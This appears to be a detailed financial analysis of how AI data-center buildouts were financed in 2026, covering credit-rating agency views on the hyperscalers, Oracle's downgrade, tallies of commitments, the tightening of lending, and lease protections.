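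Lenders can limit computing without refusing to lend. As interest rates rise, a lab needs more revenue from each chip to justify renting it, so it may order fewer chips. Epoch AI asked whether the money was available, which is easier to observe than how many projects were never proposed because they had become too expensive.

Guarantors are also scarce. A guarantor needs strong credit and a commercial reason to help, which in practice means a chip supplier or a large cloud company. Broadcom and Google gain when labs use TPUs, but they have no similar reason to support a lab that uses only Nvidia's chips. A lab that wants to choose its hardware freely may therefore have fewer ways to borrow.

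### Does one borrower's success apply to others?

Anthropic was an unusually attractive customer. Its revenue was growing faster than almost any company's, Google was already a large shareholder, and Broadcom expected a large part of its own AI sales to come from Anthropic. OpenAI, with annualized revenue above $25 billion by February, may be similar enough, but few other labs are.

Studying a successful borrower also leaves out companies that looked for money and didn't find it. In May, The Information reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing capital rather than computing equipment as the main bottleneck in the AI buildout. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power. Meeting the 156 gigawatts of data-center demand that McKinsey forecasts by 2030 could require close to $7 trillion, about 140 times what Epoch AI counted for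 Anthropic.

The two views are partly compatible, because a leading lab backed by Google and Broadcom can find money while a smaller company struggles. In October, Morgan Stanley was having trouble selling about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda while it helped arrange $63 billion for Anthropic. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore much stronger for the few largest labs than for the industry as a whole.

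The case that finance would not limit computing is also stronger for the next year or two than for the rest of the decade, because physical shortages may limit computing before finance does. In a June market commentary, Apollo (2026) wrote that TSMC's most advanced production lines were close to full through at least 2027 and that the special memory used in AI chips was in short supply. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 had risen from about $1.85 an hour in late 2025 to $2.40 in March. Apollo has an interest in this view, since scarce chips make better collateral for its loans. But if Apollo is right, more borrowing before 2028 would mostly help one lab outbid another for the same chips.

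## August and September 2026: Rating agencies reassess the largest technology companies

Google's and Broadcom's promises support most of the borrowing for Anthropic, and many other data centers depend on a large technology company as a tenant or guarantor. If one of these companies became less creditworthy, lenders to those projects could suffer along with the company's own bondholders. Between July and October 2026, rating agencies cut one company's rating, lowered the outlook on another, and tried to add up what the largest companies had promised to pay.

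### S&P's August study

On August 27, S&P Global Ratings published a study of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which now rents computing power to Anthropic and Alphabet. S&P expected the six companies' combined capex to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027. This is probably the figure for 2027 alone, because S&P also forecast more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030. If the companies spent only $1.3 trillion from 2025 through 2027, they would have to spend about $1.9 trillion a year for the next three years to reach $7 trillion.

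S&P expected all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In May, according to The DESK, S&P had expected capex at the five companies other than SpaceX to reach $1 trillion only in 2029, and cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028. Adding SpaceX probably explains only part of the change.

The recovery in 2029 depends on revenue growing faster from 2028 while capex growth slows, as S&P's models generally assume. But *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026), a Financial Times article, points out that S&P has little evidence for how much AI investments earn. None of the six companies quantifies its return on AI spending, although S&P considers that return critical to its ratings. S&P suggests that the return may be hard to calculate, or that the companies may prefer not to share it. It therefore assumes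 that they know what they are doing and that the investment will pay off.

That is a reasonable assumption about some of the most profitable companies in history. But it means that a lender who relies on Microsoft's AAA rating is partly relying on Microsoft's own judgment, so a high rating isn't independent evidence that AI spending will be profitable.

### How an obligation becomes a downgrade

Rating agencies measure a company's leverage by dividing its adjusted debt by its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. S&P publishes a leverage threshold for each company and may lower the company's rating if it expects leverage to stay above the threshold.

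Consider an invented company with $40 billion of adjusted debt and $20 billion of EBITDA. Its leverage is 2, and its threshold is 3.

1. Over the next year the company's operations bring in $16 billion after interest and taxes, but it spends $30 billion on data centers. It borrows the missing $14 billion, which raises its debt to $54 billion.
2. A lease that it signed two years ago begins. After discounting, the future rent adds $10 billion, so adjusted debt reaches $64 billion.
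3. The new data centers don't have many customers yet, so EBITDA is still $20 billion. Leverage is now 3.2.
4. The agency's rating committee decides whether leverage will soon fall below 3 again. If it doesn't expect that, it will probably lower the rating.

| Invented company | Adjusted debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $40 billion | $20 billion | 2.0 |
| End of the year | $64 billion | $20 billion | 3.2 |
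| End of the year, if EBITDA grows to $25 billion | $64 billion | $25 billion | 2.6 |
| End of the year, if the company sells $6 billion of shares | $58 billion | $20 billion | 2.9 |

The company can avoid the downgrade by earning more, or by selling shares and borrowing less. To stay exactly at the threshold without selling shares, it would need to raise EBITDA by about 7%.

Suppose the company has also ordered $12 billion of chips for delivery next year. The order usually adds nothing to its debt today. It raises leverage only if the company has to borrow to pay for the chips.

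EBITDA makes chip owners look financially stronger than they are because it leaves out depreciation, the gradual loss of an asset's value. If the company owns $50 billion of chips that last five years, it has to spend about $10 billion a year replacing them, which is half its EBITDA. A software company with the same EBITDA and debt has no such expense, so it can repay its lenders much more easily. Agencies allow for this partly by setting different thresholds for different kinds of business and by looking at cash flow.

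### Oracle's downgrade in July

On July 9 S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports S&P's reasons. Oracle had told investors to expect capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, but S&P had expected $60 billion. S&P raised its forecast of that year's cash shortfall from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion and acknowledged that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest.

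S&P expected Oracle's leverage to be around 4.5, down from its previous forecast of 4.8 but still above the threshold of 4 for Oracle's old rating. The forecast improved partly because Oracle had sold $5 billion of preferred stock in February and planned to sell $20 billion of shares. S&P probably downgraded Oracle because it had stopped expecting leverage to fall back below 4 soon. A sudden jump in leverage didn't cause the downgrade, since S&P had kept a negative outlook on Oracle for a year.

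Oracle also had $260 billion of leases that had not begun. According to its annual report, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*, they last 15 to 19 years and should start by fiscal 2029. PPC Land writes that S&P added the $260 billion to Oracle's debt, along with $13 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for power. S&P is very unlikely to have added the full amount at once, because with Oracle's $117 billion of bonds included, leverage would be 4.5 only if Oracle earned more than $80 billion a year, far more than it does. S&P presumably discounts the leases and counts them as they begin.

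The threshold for a further downgrade, to junk, is leverage of 4.5, almost exactly where S&P expects Oracle to be. S&P could also lower the rating if it no longer expected Oracle to have positive free operating cash flow by fiscal 2029. The outlook is nevertheless stable, because S&P expects the cash shortfall to peak this fiscal year and thinks Oracle would sell more shares to protect its rating. An upgrade would require leverage of about 3.5, which S&P considers unlikely within two years.

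OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, could upset this forecast. It accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in unfilled orders. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose revenue and still owe rent on the data centers, perhaps for more than 15 years. Oracle could look for other tenants, but they would probably pay less. S&P thinks Oracle would do worse in a slump than the other hyperscalers, which could use more of their spare computing power themselves and have more money to wait for demand to return.

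A cut to junk for Oracle would affect far more investors than a typical downgrade. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* describes Oracle as the second-largest non-financial borrower in a widely used index of US corporate bonds. Funds restricted to investment-grade bonds would have to sell their Oracle debt. Developers whose main tenant is Oracle might also find it harder to refinance. Moody's rating in July was slightly higher, at Baa2, two steps above junk, with a negative outlook.

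### Ratings and thresholds at the five companies

| Company | S&P rating and outlook in May | Latest known | Leverage threshold for a downgrade | S&P's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA, stable | No change reported | About 1 | Well below the threshold |
| Alphabet | AA+, stable | No change reported | No figure available | Well below the threshold |
| Amazon | AA, stable | No change reported | No figure available | May pass the threshold by 2027 |
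| Meta | AA-, stable | AA-, negative (October) | No figure available | Above 1.0 in 2027 |
| Oracle | BBB, negative | BBB-, stable (July) | 4.5 | About 4.5 in fiscal 2027 |

Microsoft's threshold is the lowest known because the highest rating allows the least debt. If Microsoft passed it and lost its AAA rating, landlords and lenders would still have one of the safest tenants in the world, whereas Oracle would fall to junk status if its rating were cut one more step.

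S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative at the end of October. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and its leverage to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to above 1.0. S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its competitors to make money from AI, and is unsure how soon the revenue will exceed the rising costs. Estrada's *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (2026) also links the change to uncertainty about when AI spending will pay off.

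A negative outlook means that S&P might lower the rating within about two years. A one-step cut would leave Meta far above junk. But S&P rated the Hyperion debt one step below Meta, so it would probably lower the debt's rating too.

The evidence about Amazon is weaker. Nangle reads one of S&P's charts as showing that Amazon will pass its threshold by 2027 unless its earnings rise or its capex slows. 鲍's Wallstreetcn article *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* reports that S&P singled out Amazon as at risk of losing its AA rating. Passing the threshold wouldn't cause an automatic downgrade. Nangle notes that a committee makes the decision and may find good reasons not to lower the rating.

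### Moody's count of $2.8 trillion

In September, David Gonzales and Alastair Drake of Moody's, who had counted $662 billion of leases in February, published a much larger total. They found about $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at the same five companies, eight times the $350 billion of 2023. An off-balance-sheet obligation is a promise that a company doesn't yet record as a liability. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) gives the parts of the total:

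| Type of obligation | Last year | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion | About $1.09 trillion |
| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |
| Total | About $1.24 trillion | About $2.8 trillion |

The report gives the lease figure only as more than $1 trillion. The $1.09 trillion comes from subtracting the other two types from the total.

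The $2.8 trillion is more than four times February's $662 billion, mostly because it includes purchases and guarantees, which Moody's had left out of the February total. Leases rose by about 65%, and all three types of obligation together rose to a little over twice their earlier level.

Purchase commitments grew fastest, roughly tripling. These are contracts to buy goods or services later, such as servers or electricity. Commitments to buy servers are future capex, so forecasts such as S&P's $1.3 trillion for 2027 should already include much of this spending. Adding Moody's total to a capex forecast would count many of the same servers twice.

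Looking at leases alone can also be misleading about which company has committed the most. At the end of June, Alphabet had $85 billion of leases that had not yet started. Microsoft had $329 billion, up from $93 billion a year earlier, according to 9fin, a news service for debt investors. But by October Alphabet had the largest total commitments of the five, at more than $1 trillion, because it had signed so many purchase contracts.

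Moody's stressed that the companies were following US accounting rules and that some of the commitments would never lead to a payment. Gonzales and Drake worried about the size of the total and how much it grew every quarter.

### Why the other totals differ

In August, KBRA (2026) had counted an even larger total of about $3.2 trillion in commitments, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024, but it included Nvidia and Broadcom. It also counted guarantees at the most the company could have to pay. That way, Broadcom's promise on the Apollo loan would count as $29 billion, even though Broadcom will probably pay much less or nothing.

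KBRA's total also counts some equipment twice because it includes chip suppliers. When Google orders chips from Broadcom, Broadcom orders parts to make them. Both orders are real commitments, but they produce only one set of chips. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much new equipment the industry will receive. It is more useful for judging each company's own risk, since Broadcom would still have to pay for the parts if Google cancelled.

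By October 30 Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in commitments at the same five companies that Moody's covered. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Bloomberg's July count, which excluded Oracle, was about $2.4 trillion. Oracle's leases and purchases came to roughly $270 billion in May, so the other four companies must have added about $500 billion in three months.

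According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Bloomberg's count leaves out existing debt and leases already running, but includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer devices and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. Microsoft's figure for purchases was also four months old, last updated in June.

Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026) cites a much lower Nikkei Asia estimate of $1.65 trillion for the same five companies but doesn't explain what the estimate covers.

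| Count | Total | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February | $662 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Leases not yet commenced |
| KBRA, August | $3.2 trillion | The same five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Those leases, purchase, construction, supply and cloud contracts, and guarantees at their maximum |
| Moody's, September | $2.8 trillion | The same five | Those leases, purchase commitments and guarantees |
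| Bloomberg, October | More than $3 trillion | The same five | Those leases and other purchase commitments |
| 9fin, latest results | $2.7 trillion | The same five, Nvidia and SpaceX | Those leases and firm purchase and supply contracts |

Moody's September count is the best of these for tracking the five hyperscalers over time, because it separates the three types of obligation and gives an earlier figure for each. All of the totals include even distant payments in full, so none is a forecast of debt.

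The totals may also miss some obligations. *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports S&P's view that the companies probably have further AI-related liabilities. According to *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (EconoTimes, 2026), S&P's Mark Habib was referring to cases where a hyperscaler in effect guarantees a large data center or supports a smaller AI company. Some of these promises may appear neither in the hyperscaler's accounts nor in any deal that S&P rates. Habib had no estimate of their size, so they can't be added to the table.

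### Apollo's caution in September

On September 16, Apollo's Torsten Slok warned that hyperscaler debt was becoming riskier. He cited the rising price of credit default swaps on hyperscalers, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default. Slok attributed the increase to rising debt, negative free cash flow and doubts about the payback on equipment that loses value (Mark, 2026, *Hyperscaler debt signals warning sign, Apollo cautions*, excerpting a CNBC report).

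The price may also have risen because banks that handle large sales of new bonds often buy this insurance to protect themselves, which can push up its price even if the borrower is as safe as before. Slok rejected this explanation because the price of insurance on the banks' own debt had not risen in the same way. That is evidence against a general rush to hedge new bonds, but it doesn't rule out heavy buying of insurance on a few technology companies to which banks had lent unusually large amounts. Both explanations could be partly true.

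The warning also weakens Slok's June argument that guaranteed data-center loans carry the same underlying risk as the guarantors' own bonds. If those bonds are becoming riskier, the guaranteed loans are too.

### The case for calm

The strongest companies have very large earnings compared with their debts. KBRA found that six of its seven companies had leverage below 1.5, counting leases already running. According to the brokerage Webull, Moody's thought in July that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had some of the strongest balance sheets in the world and were unlikely to lose their investment-grade ratings soon.

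The companies also have many years to pay what they owe. If all $1.3 trillion of future leases in Bloomberg's count started tomorrow and lasted 15 years, the rent would average about $87 billion a year. Moody's puts the combined cash flow of the same five companies and CoreWeave, after dividends, at $644 billion in the year to June, so the rent would equal about 13% of it. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years, which would spread the cost over a longer period.

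A company may never have to pay the full amount of its other commitments. KBRA treats fixed debts, operating contracts and guarantees separately because a company may be able to cancel some contracts and pays on a guarantee only if someone else defaults. A company can also resell or repurpose chips it no longer needs, though probably at a loss if its competitors also have too many.

Companies can also raise money by selling shares, which they never have to repay. In August Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that Alphabet had announced an $85 billion program of share sales and had recorded its first quarter of negative cash flow since it went public in 2004. The share sales would equal about 2% of Alphabet's market value of $4.1 trillion. Oracle's planned $20 billion is about 6% of its value, so Oracle, which most needs new shareholders' money, has to sell a larger stake in itself. If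 its share price fell, it would have to sell an even larger stake to raise the same amount.

These arguments are convincing for Microsoft and Alphabet. For Meta and Amazon, they are convincing about the companies' ability to pay their debts, but not about whether they will keep their current ratings. They are much less convincing for Oracle, which has little room for disappointing earnings and depends heavily on one customer.

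Even the strongest companies become less able to cut spending as their commitments grow, which weakens one reason for being calm about their credit. A hyperscaler can drop a planned data center if demand falls, but it has much less spending left to cut once it has signed a 15-year lease and ordered the chips. KBRA also warns that commitments are reducing the companies' future financial flexibility.

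The companies also depend on one another. According to 鲍, S&P warned that a default by one party could hurt those that had lent to it, had guaranteed its assets or were waiting for payment. In a slump, companies might therefore have to pay out on several guarantees at once while their profits were falling. Habib named disappointing profits as the main danger to the hyperscalers' ratings.

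## September to December 2026: Lenders become more cautious

AI debt sales slowed abruptly in September 2026. Companies worldwide sold about $23 billion that month, down from $113 billion in June. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, an article by 高 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes both figures to a Morgan Stanley report.

Lenders kept lending despite the 80% fall over three months. The largest technology companies could still borrow when they wanted to, but several smaller ones had to accept tougher terms.

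### How far borrowing fell

Morgan Stanley's count includes the big technology companies' bonds in several currencies, junk bonds, some loans, and securities backed by data-center mortgages and rents. It isn't clear whether the count also includes privately arranged debt such as the Apollo loan for Anthropic's chips.

June is a poor baseline. Nvidia raised $25 billion in its first bond sale in five years, and SpaceX raised $25 billion around the same time, according to Fortune (2026). If Morgan Stanley counts both sales in June, they make up more than 40% of that month's total.

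| Period | AI-related debt sold per month |
|---|---|
| 2025, average | $18 billion |
| January to August 2026, average | $55 billion |
| June 2026 | $113 billion |
| September 2026 | $23 billion |

The averages are calculated from Morgan Stanley's totals of $216 billion for 2025 and $466 billion for the first nine months of 2026. September's total was 58% below the average for the previous eight months, but still above the monthly average for 2025, when few people thought AI companies were short of lenders.

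The US investment-grade market accounts for much of the drop. AI companies sold no bonds there in September. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already sold about $132 billion of investment-grade bonds during the year, roughly 25 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Amazon raised £4.25 billion in the British market instead.

Borrowing in October and November is harder to measure. A headline beside EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) put the year's AI debt at $489 billion by October 30. Four weeks later, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave an estimate of $599 billion without naming its source. If both figures used Morgan Stanley's definition, companies raised only $23 billion in October and then $110 billion in November, almost as much as in June.

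That is a big "if", because the published totals clearly don't count the same things:

| Count | Total for 2026 so far |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, around early August | Nearly $500 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, end of September | $466 billion |
| EconoTimes headline, October 30 | $489 billion |
| Federal Reserve, by October | More than $680 billion |
| Unnamed estimate, November 28 | $599 billion |

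Goldman Sachs (2026) reported a higher total in the summer than Morgan Stanley did at the end of September. The Federal Reserve's figure covers debt related to advanced computing, including bonds sold only to large institutions, but leaves out some private placements. The monthly figures for October and November are therefore guesses. A recovery is still likely, since Morgan Stanley had expected the hyperscalers to return to the US market before the end of the year, but not in a rush like the one in late 2025.

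### What weaker borrowers had to offer

Total borrowing is a poor measure of how cautious lenders are. Microsoft can postpone a bond sale and use its cash, while a developer with a half-built data center has to take whatever terms it can get.

CoreWeave borrows repeatedly against its customers' contracts. The Next Web put CoreWeave's total debt at about $30 billion in June, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, and the company still had a junk rating. Lenders can accept a lower interest rate on a loan backed by a strong customer's contract than on one backed only by CoreWeave's promise to pay.

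In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged such a loan for up to $8.5 billion. Moody's rated it A3, well within investment grade. The trade site Converge Digest reports an interest rate of 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar borrowing, or about 5.9% fixed.

On November 30, CoreWeave was seeking another $4.3 billion, this time against a contract with Meta. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) gives a price of 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark, probably also SOFR. That is one point more than the March loan, which would cost CoreWeave an extra $43 million a year on the full amount. Differences between the two loans may explain some of the increase, and the price could still change before the sale. But the increase is striking because Meta is one of the strongest customers CoreWeave could have.

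CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August exposed lenders to a different risk, because it lasts about five years and the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repaid a fifth of the loan each year, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. It would then have to renew the contract or rent three-year-old chips to another customer.

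Despite having a tenant under contract, CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions in September to finance the data center it is developing for Meta, The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports. Debt for a data center linked to the trading firm Jane Street soured the same month, Campbell reports in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*. Even with a creditworthy tenant, lenders in these deals can lose money if the building isn't finished, because the tenant doesn't owe rent until then.

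SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, easily sold about $10 billion of junk bonds in September, more than two fifths of all the AI debt that Morgan Stanley counted that month. September's total for riskier borrowers looks healthy only because of that sale. Without it, junk bonds and similar loans would have come to only about $4 billion. For comparison, US technology companies sold a record $27.8 billion of junk bonds in the second quarter, or about $9 billion a month, according to White & Case's *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture* (2026).

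Oracle falls between these groups. Its BBB- rating still gave it access to the investment-grade market, but like every other AI company, it sold no dollar bonds there in September. Morgan Stanley also leaves Oracle out of its group of high-quality hyperscalers. In late October, the bank's strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans despite higher borrowing costs, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). They thought companies with lower ratings might have to limit capex or pledge assets to get loans. Oracle has many assets to pledge, but lenders with a claim on particular data centers would be repaid from those assets before Oracle's ordinary bondholders.

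### Volta's data center in Norway

Lenders had the most reason to hesitate over Volta Infra Holdings, a cloud company founded in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to buy about $10 billion of computing from Volta over six years. The chips will be in Tydal, Norway, where Volta is leasing a data center from Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026) gives the capacity as 133 megawatts, with the handover in two phases through March 2027.

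In August, JPMorgan began approaching lenders about $5 billion of debt for Volta's AI data centers. Volta was then seven months old and had raised $300 million from shareholders, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026). By mid-October the debt was on offer with high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings, which DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took as signs that lenders were nervous. Such provisions usually make the borrower pay more if its rating is lower than expected.

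Anthropic's payments, which average about $1.7 billion a year, could probably cover the debt if everything went to plan. Suppose Volta borrows $5 billion at 10%, an assumed rate, and repays it in equal annual payments over six years. It would owe lenders about $1.15 billion a year and have about $500 million left for Bitdeer's rent, electricity and other costs.

A delay would be much harder for Volta to survive. At 10%, interest on the full $5 billion is about $42 million a month. The $300 million from shareholders would cover seven months of interest if Volta had spent none of it on anything else.

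Volta also has a sixteen-year lease with Bitdeer supporting its six-year contract with Anthropic. After six years, it would need a new customer to help pay ten more years of rent. The lenders in this example would have their money back by then, but Bitdeer would still depend on Volta for rent.

JPMorgan has also provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if somebody else doesn't. In *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*, Park says the letter backs the Anthropic agreement. If it covers payments that Anthropic misses, the $1.3 billion would be enough for about nine months of them.

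### Interest rates, revenue and the supply of bonds

Higher interest rates are the simplest explanation for the slowdown. Ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 5% by the end of September. Investors expected almost four more Federal Reserve rate increases, while Morgan Stanley's economists expected two. Investors in high-quality corporate bonds had lost 3% since January, because existing bonds lose value when new ones pay more.

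Interest rates matter most for a single project, whose rent is already fixed by contract. If a data center has $100 million a year for debt payments, it can support a 15-year loan of about $911 million at 7% interest, but only $856 million at 8%. At 8%, the developer has to find another $55 million, negotiate a higher rent or wait. Morgan Stanley thought some projects were having this trouble. It thought higher rates mattered little to the strongest hyperscalers, since they had more cash than debt.

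But rates rose for everybody, so higher rates alone wouldn't explain why lenders treated some borrowers more cautiously than others. In September, buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Slok had noted that month that insurance against a hyperscaler's default was getting more expensive. It had previously cost about the same as insurance against a bank's default but had come to cost 0.6 percentage points a year more, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

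Doubts about AI revenue might make lenders more cautious. In September, Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* said the assumption was that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow would triple, from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Morgan Stanley expected six companies to spend about $1.4 trillion on capex in 2027. If capex stayed at that level and cash flow reached $2 trillion, they would have about $600 billion a year to spare. If cash flow only doubled, to $1.2 trillion, they would be about $200 billion short. The two forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies, but they show how much the companies' ability to fund their capex depends on future revenue.

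There is less evidence that these doubts caused the September slowdown. In its November outlook for 2027, Moody's still described closer attention to revenue as a possibility. Deccan Chronicle's *Credit Conditions Across The World May Weaken In 2027* (2026) reports that Moody's thought AI investment would probably remain massive, but that investors may increasingly ask whether revenue and productivity gains justify it. Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026) reports that Moody's expected credit conditions to weaken mainly because of higher financing costs and energy prices. AI shares fell sharply in November, too late to have caused the drop in bond sales in September.

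The remaining explanation is that companies sold too many bonds too quickly. Many bond funds limit how much of one company's debt they hold. Suppose a $10 billion fund can put at most 2% of its money into Amazon. Once it owns $200 million of Amazon's bonds, it can't buy more without selling some, even if the manager thinks Amazon is safe. When many funds are close to their limits on a company, that company has to pay more interest to attract buyers for its next bond.

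Unexpected bond sales make this worse, because a fund can't save room for them. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) describes credit strategists complaining in October that AI borrowing would go on for years and that companies signaled it poorly. In July, Fortune reported that the five largest hyperscalers were expected to sell $175 billion of bonds in 2026. By late November, one estimate put their sales at $228 billion to $296 billion, 30% to 70% more.

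An oversupply of bonds probably explains most of the fall in volume. The companies that stopped selling bonds in the US in September were mainly those that had already sold a lot and could wait. The oversupply also explains why investors preferred a bank's bonds to Amazon's without believing that Amazon was in trouble.

It explains the harder terms for CleanSpark and Volta less well, since most bond funds were very unlikely to have held large amounts of either company's debt. Higher rates and doubts about individual projects probably mattered more. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) attributes lenders' growing caution about data centers in general partly to local opposition to construction. Morgan Stanley also thought that problems with permits, power and politics were holding back new projects. Some of the missing debt may therefore belong to projects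 that weren't ready to borrow at any interest rate.

Morgan Stanley called September a pause rather than a retreat. The bank has an interest in this view because it helps sell debt for CoreWeave, TeraWulf and Anthropic's chips. But the higher totals in November support it, even allowing for the different definitions.

### Moody's study of private credit

In research published on October 27, Moody's identified three risks in private credit: growing exposure to AI, business ties among the companies involved, and a large volume of loans due between 2027 and 2029. The third isn't specific to AI. Many private loans date from 2020 to 2022, when interest rates were much lower, and borrowers will have to refinance them at today's rates.

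Some ordinary borrowers were already struggling. According to the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, Moody's expected 5.8% of 607 companies without public ratings, or about 35, to default in the year to June 2026. Their loans are held in collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are funds that pool loans and sell tranches to investors.

Most of these are not data-center companies, but the same insurers and credit funds often lend to both kinds. If those lenders lose money on other loans in 2027, they may have less to lend to data centers that need refinancing. Many construction loans from 2024 and 2025 will fall due in the same period, so developers could have to compete with hundreds of non-AI borrowers for new loans.

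Moody's also worried about possible delays in construction, power, testing or the tenant's own preparations, which defer rent and make refinancing harder. Because a finished building can still lack electricity or paying users, Moody's advises lenders to check whether a data center is operating and bringing in cash, not just whether the developer has finished it or signed a tenant.

Business ties can also make a weak borrower look healthy for a while. In a hypothetical example, an SPV borrows $8 billion to buy chips from a chip maker and rents them to an AI company, which pays the first year's rent with $2 billion that the chip maker invested in it. For that year, the chip maker reports strong sales and the lenders receive every payment on time, even if the AI company has no customers. If the AI company then fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a buyer, and the lenders have chips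 to sell while the chip maker is in difficulty.

Real arrangements are less extreme, and Anthropic has plenty of customers, but large companies often act as investors, suppliers and customers in the same chain. The Bank of England similarly warned in November that joint ventures, SPVs and circular financing can hide who bears the risk. It estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including their debts. The totals from Moody's and Bloomberg are smaller partly because they leave out existing debt.

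Moody's also noted that investment-grade customers, long contracts or guarantees from large technology companies protect many private loans for AI, and that banks frequently lend alongside the private funds.

### Do long leases protect lenders?

Three of the largest investment firms in this market made much the same case to their own investors in late October:

| Firm | Usual length of lease | Other protection |
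|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl | 15 to 20 years | Rent rises every year |
| Ares | 12 to 15 years | Investment-grade hyperscalers sign before construction and have no right to terminate |
| Blackstone | 15 to 20 years for most of its data centers | 96% of its tenants and other counterparties are investment grade |

EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, is the source for these terms. Ares also links its rents to inflation.

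A lease like this is strong protection against a temporary fall in demand, because the tenant still owes the rent. The tenant has no right to terminate, so if the contract holds up as Ares describes it, the tenant can't use a late opening or a cheaper building nearby to renegotiate.

But the rent usually starts only when the data center is ready, so a lease does little to reduce the risk of the construction delays that worried Moody's. Blue Owl has close to 14 gigawatts of leased and owned capacity and another 21 gigawatts in future projects, so it will face this risk for years.

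"Investment grade" also covers a wide range of credit quality. Oracle qualifies with a rating one step above junk, which it could lose over the course of a 15-year lease. Blackstone reported that its counterparties have an average market value of $2.5 trillion, but a few very large companies can greatly raise such an average.

Some of these firms' deals are shorter. Meta's first leases at Hyperion, which Blue Owl mostly owns, last only four years. Blackstone's loans for Anthropic's chips rely on a tenant without an investment-grade rating.

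The contracts behind newer kinds of AI debt are often much shorter than the leases that Blue Owl and Ares describe:

| Deal | Customer's commitment | What the commitment has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo loan for Anthropic's chips | 5 years | Senior notes that the rent should repay in 5 years |
| CoreWeave's August loan | About 3 years on average | A loan of about 5 years |
| Volta in Norway | 6 years | $5 billion of debt and a 16-year lease |
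| TeraWulf in Kentucky | 20 years | About $5 billion of planned bonds |

The Apollo loan doesn't need a longer lease, because its senior lenders should be repaid before the current one ends. CoreWeave's lenders are more exposed. The argument for long leases is therefore convincing for many finished buildings with strong tenants, but it doesn't apply to the whole market.

Michael Arougheti, the chief executive of Ares, estimated that AI would need more than $5 trillion through 2030, including about $2 trillion for data-center buildings and their power supply. He described borrowers moving from equity and investment-grade debt toward riskier loans and private credit. That shift is good for Ares's business, but more of the money may depend on borrowers without the strongest credit.

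### Which of Moody's earlier risks had appeared

Moody's original worry about energy had partly come true by December. Trouble getting permits and power was delaying projects, and lenders were charging more for the risk or asking developers for concessions. The delays had mostly made debt more expensive and harder to arrange. No lender in the deals above had yet lost money because a tenant couldn't move in.

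The long-term commitments that Moody's counted in February had also kept growing. According to the Federal Reserve, hyperscalers had enough cash flow until 2026 to invest at this level without much debt, but that was no longer true.

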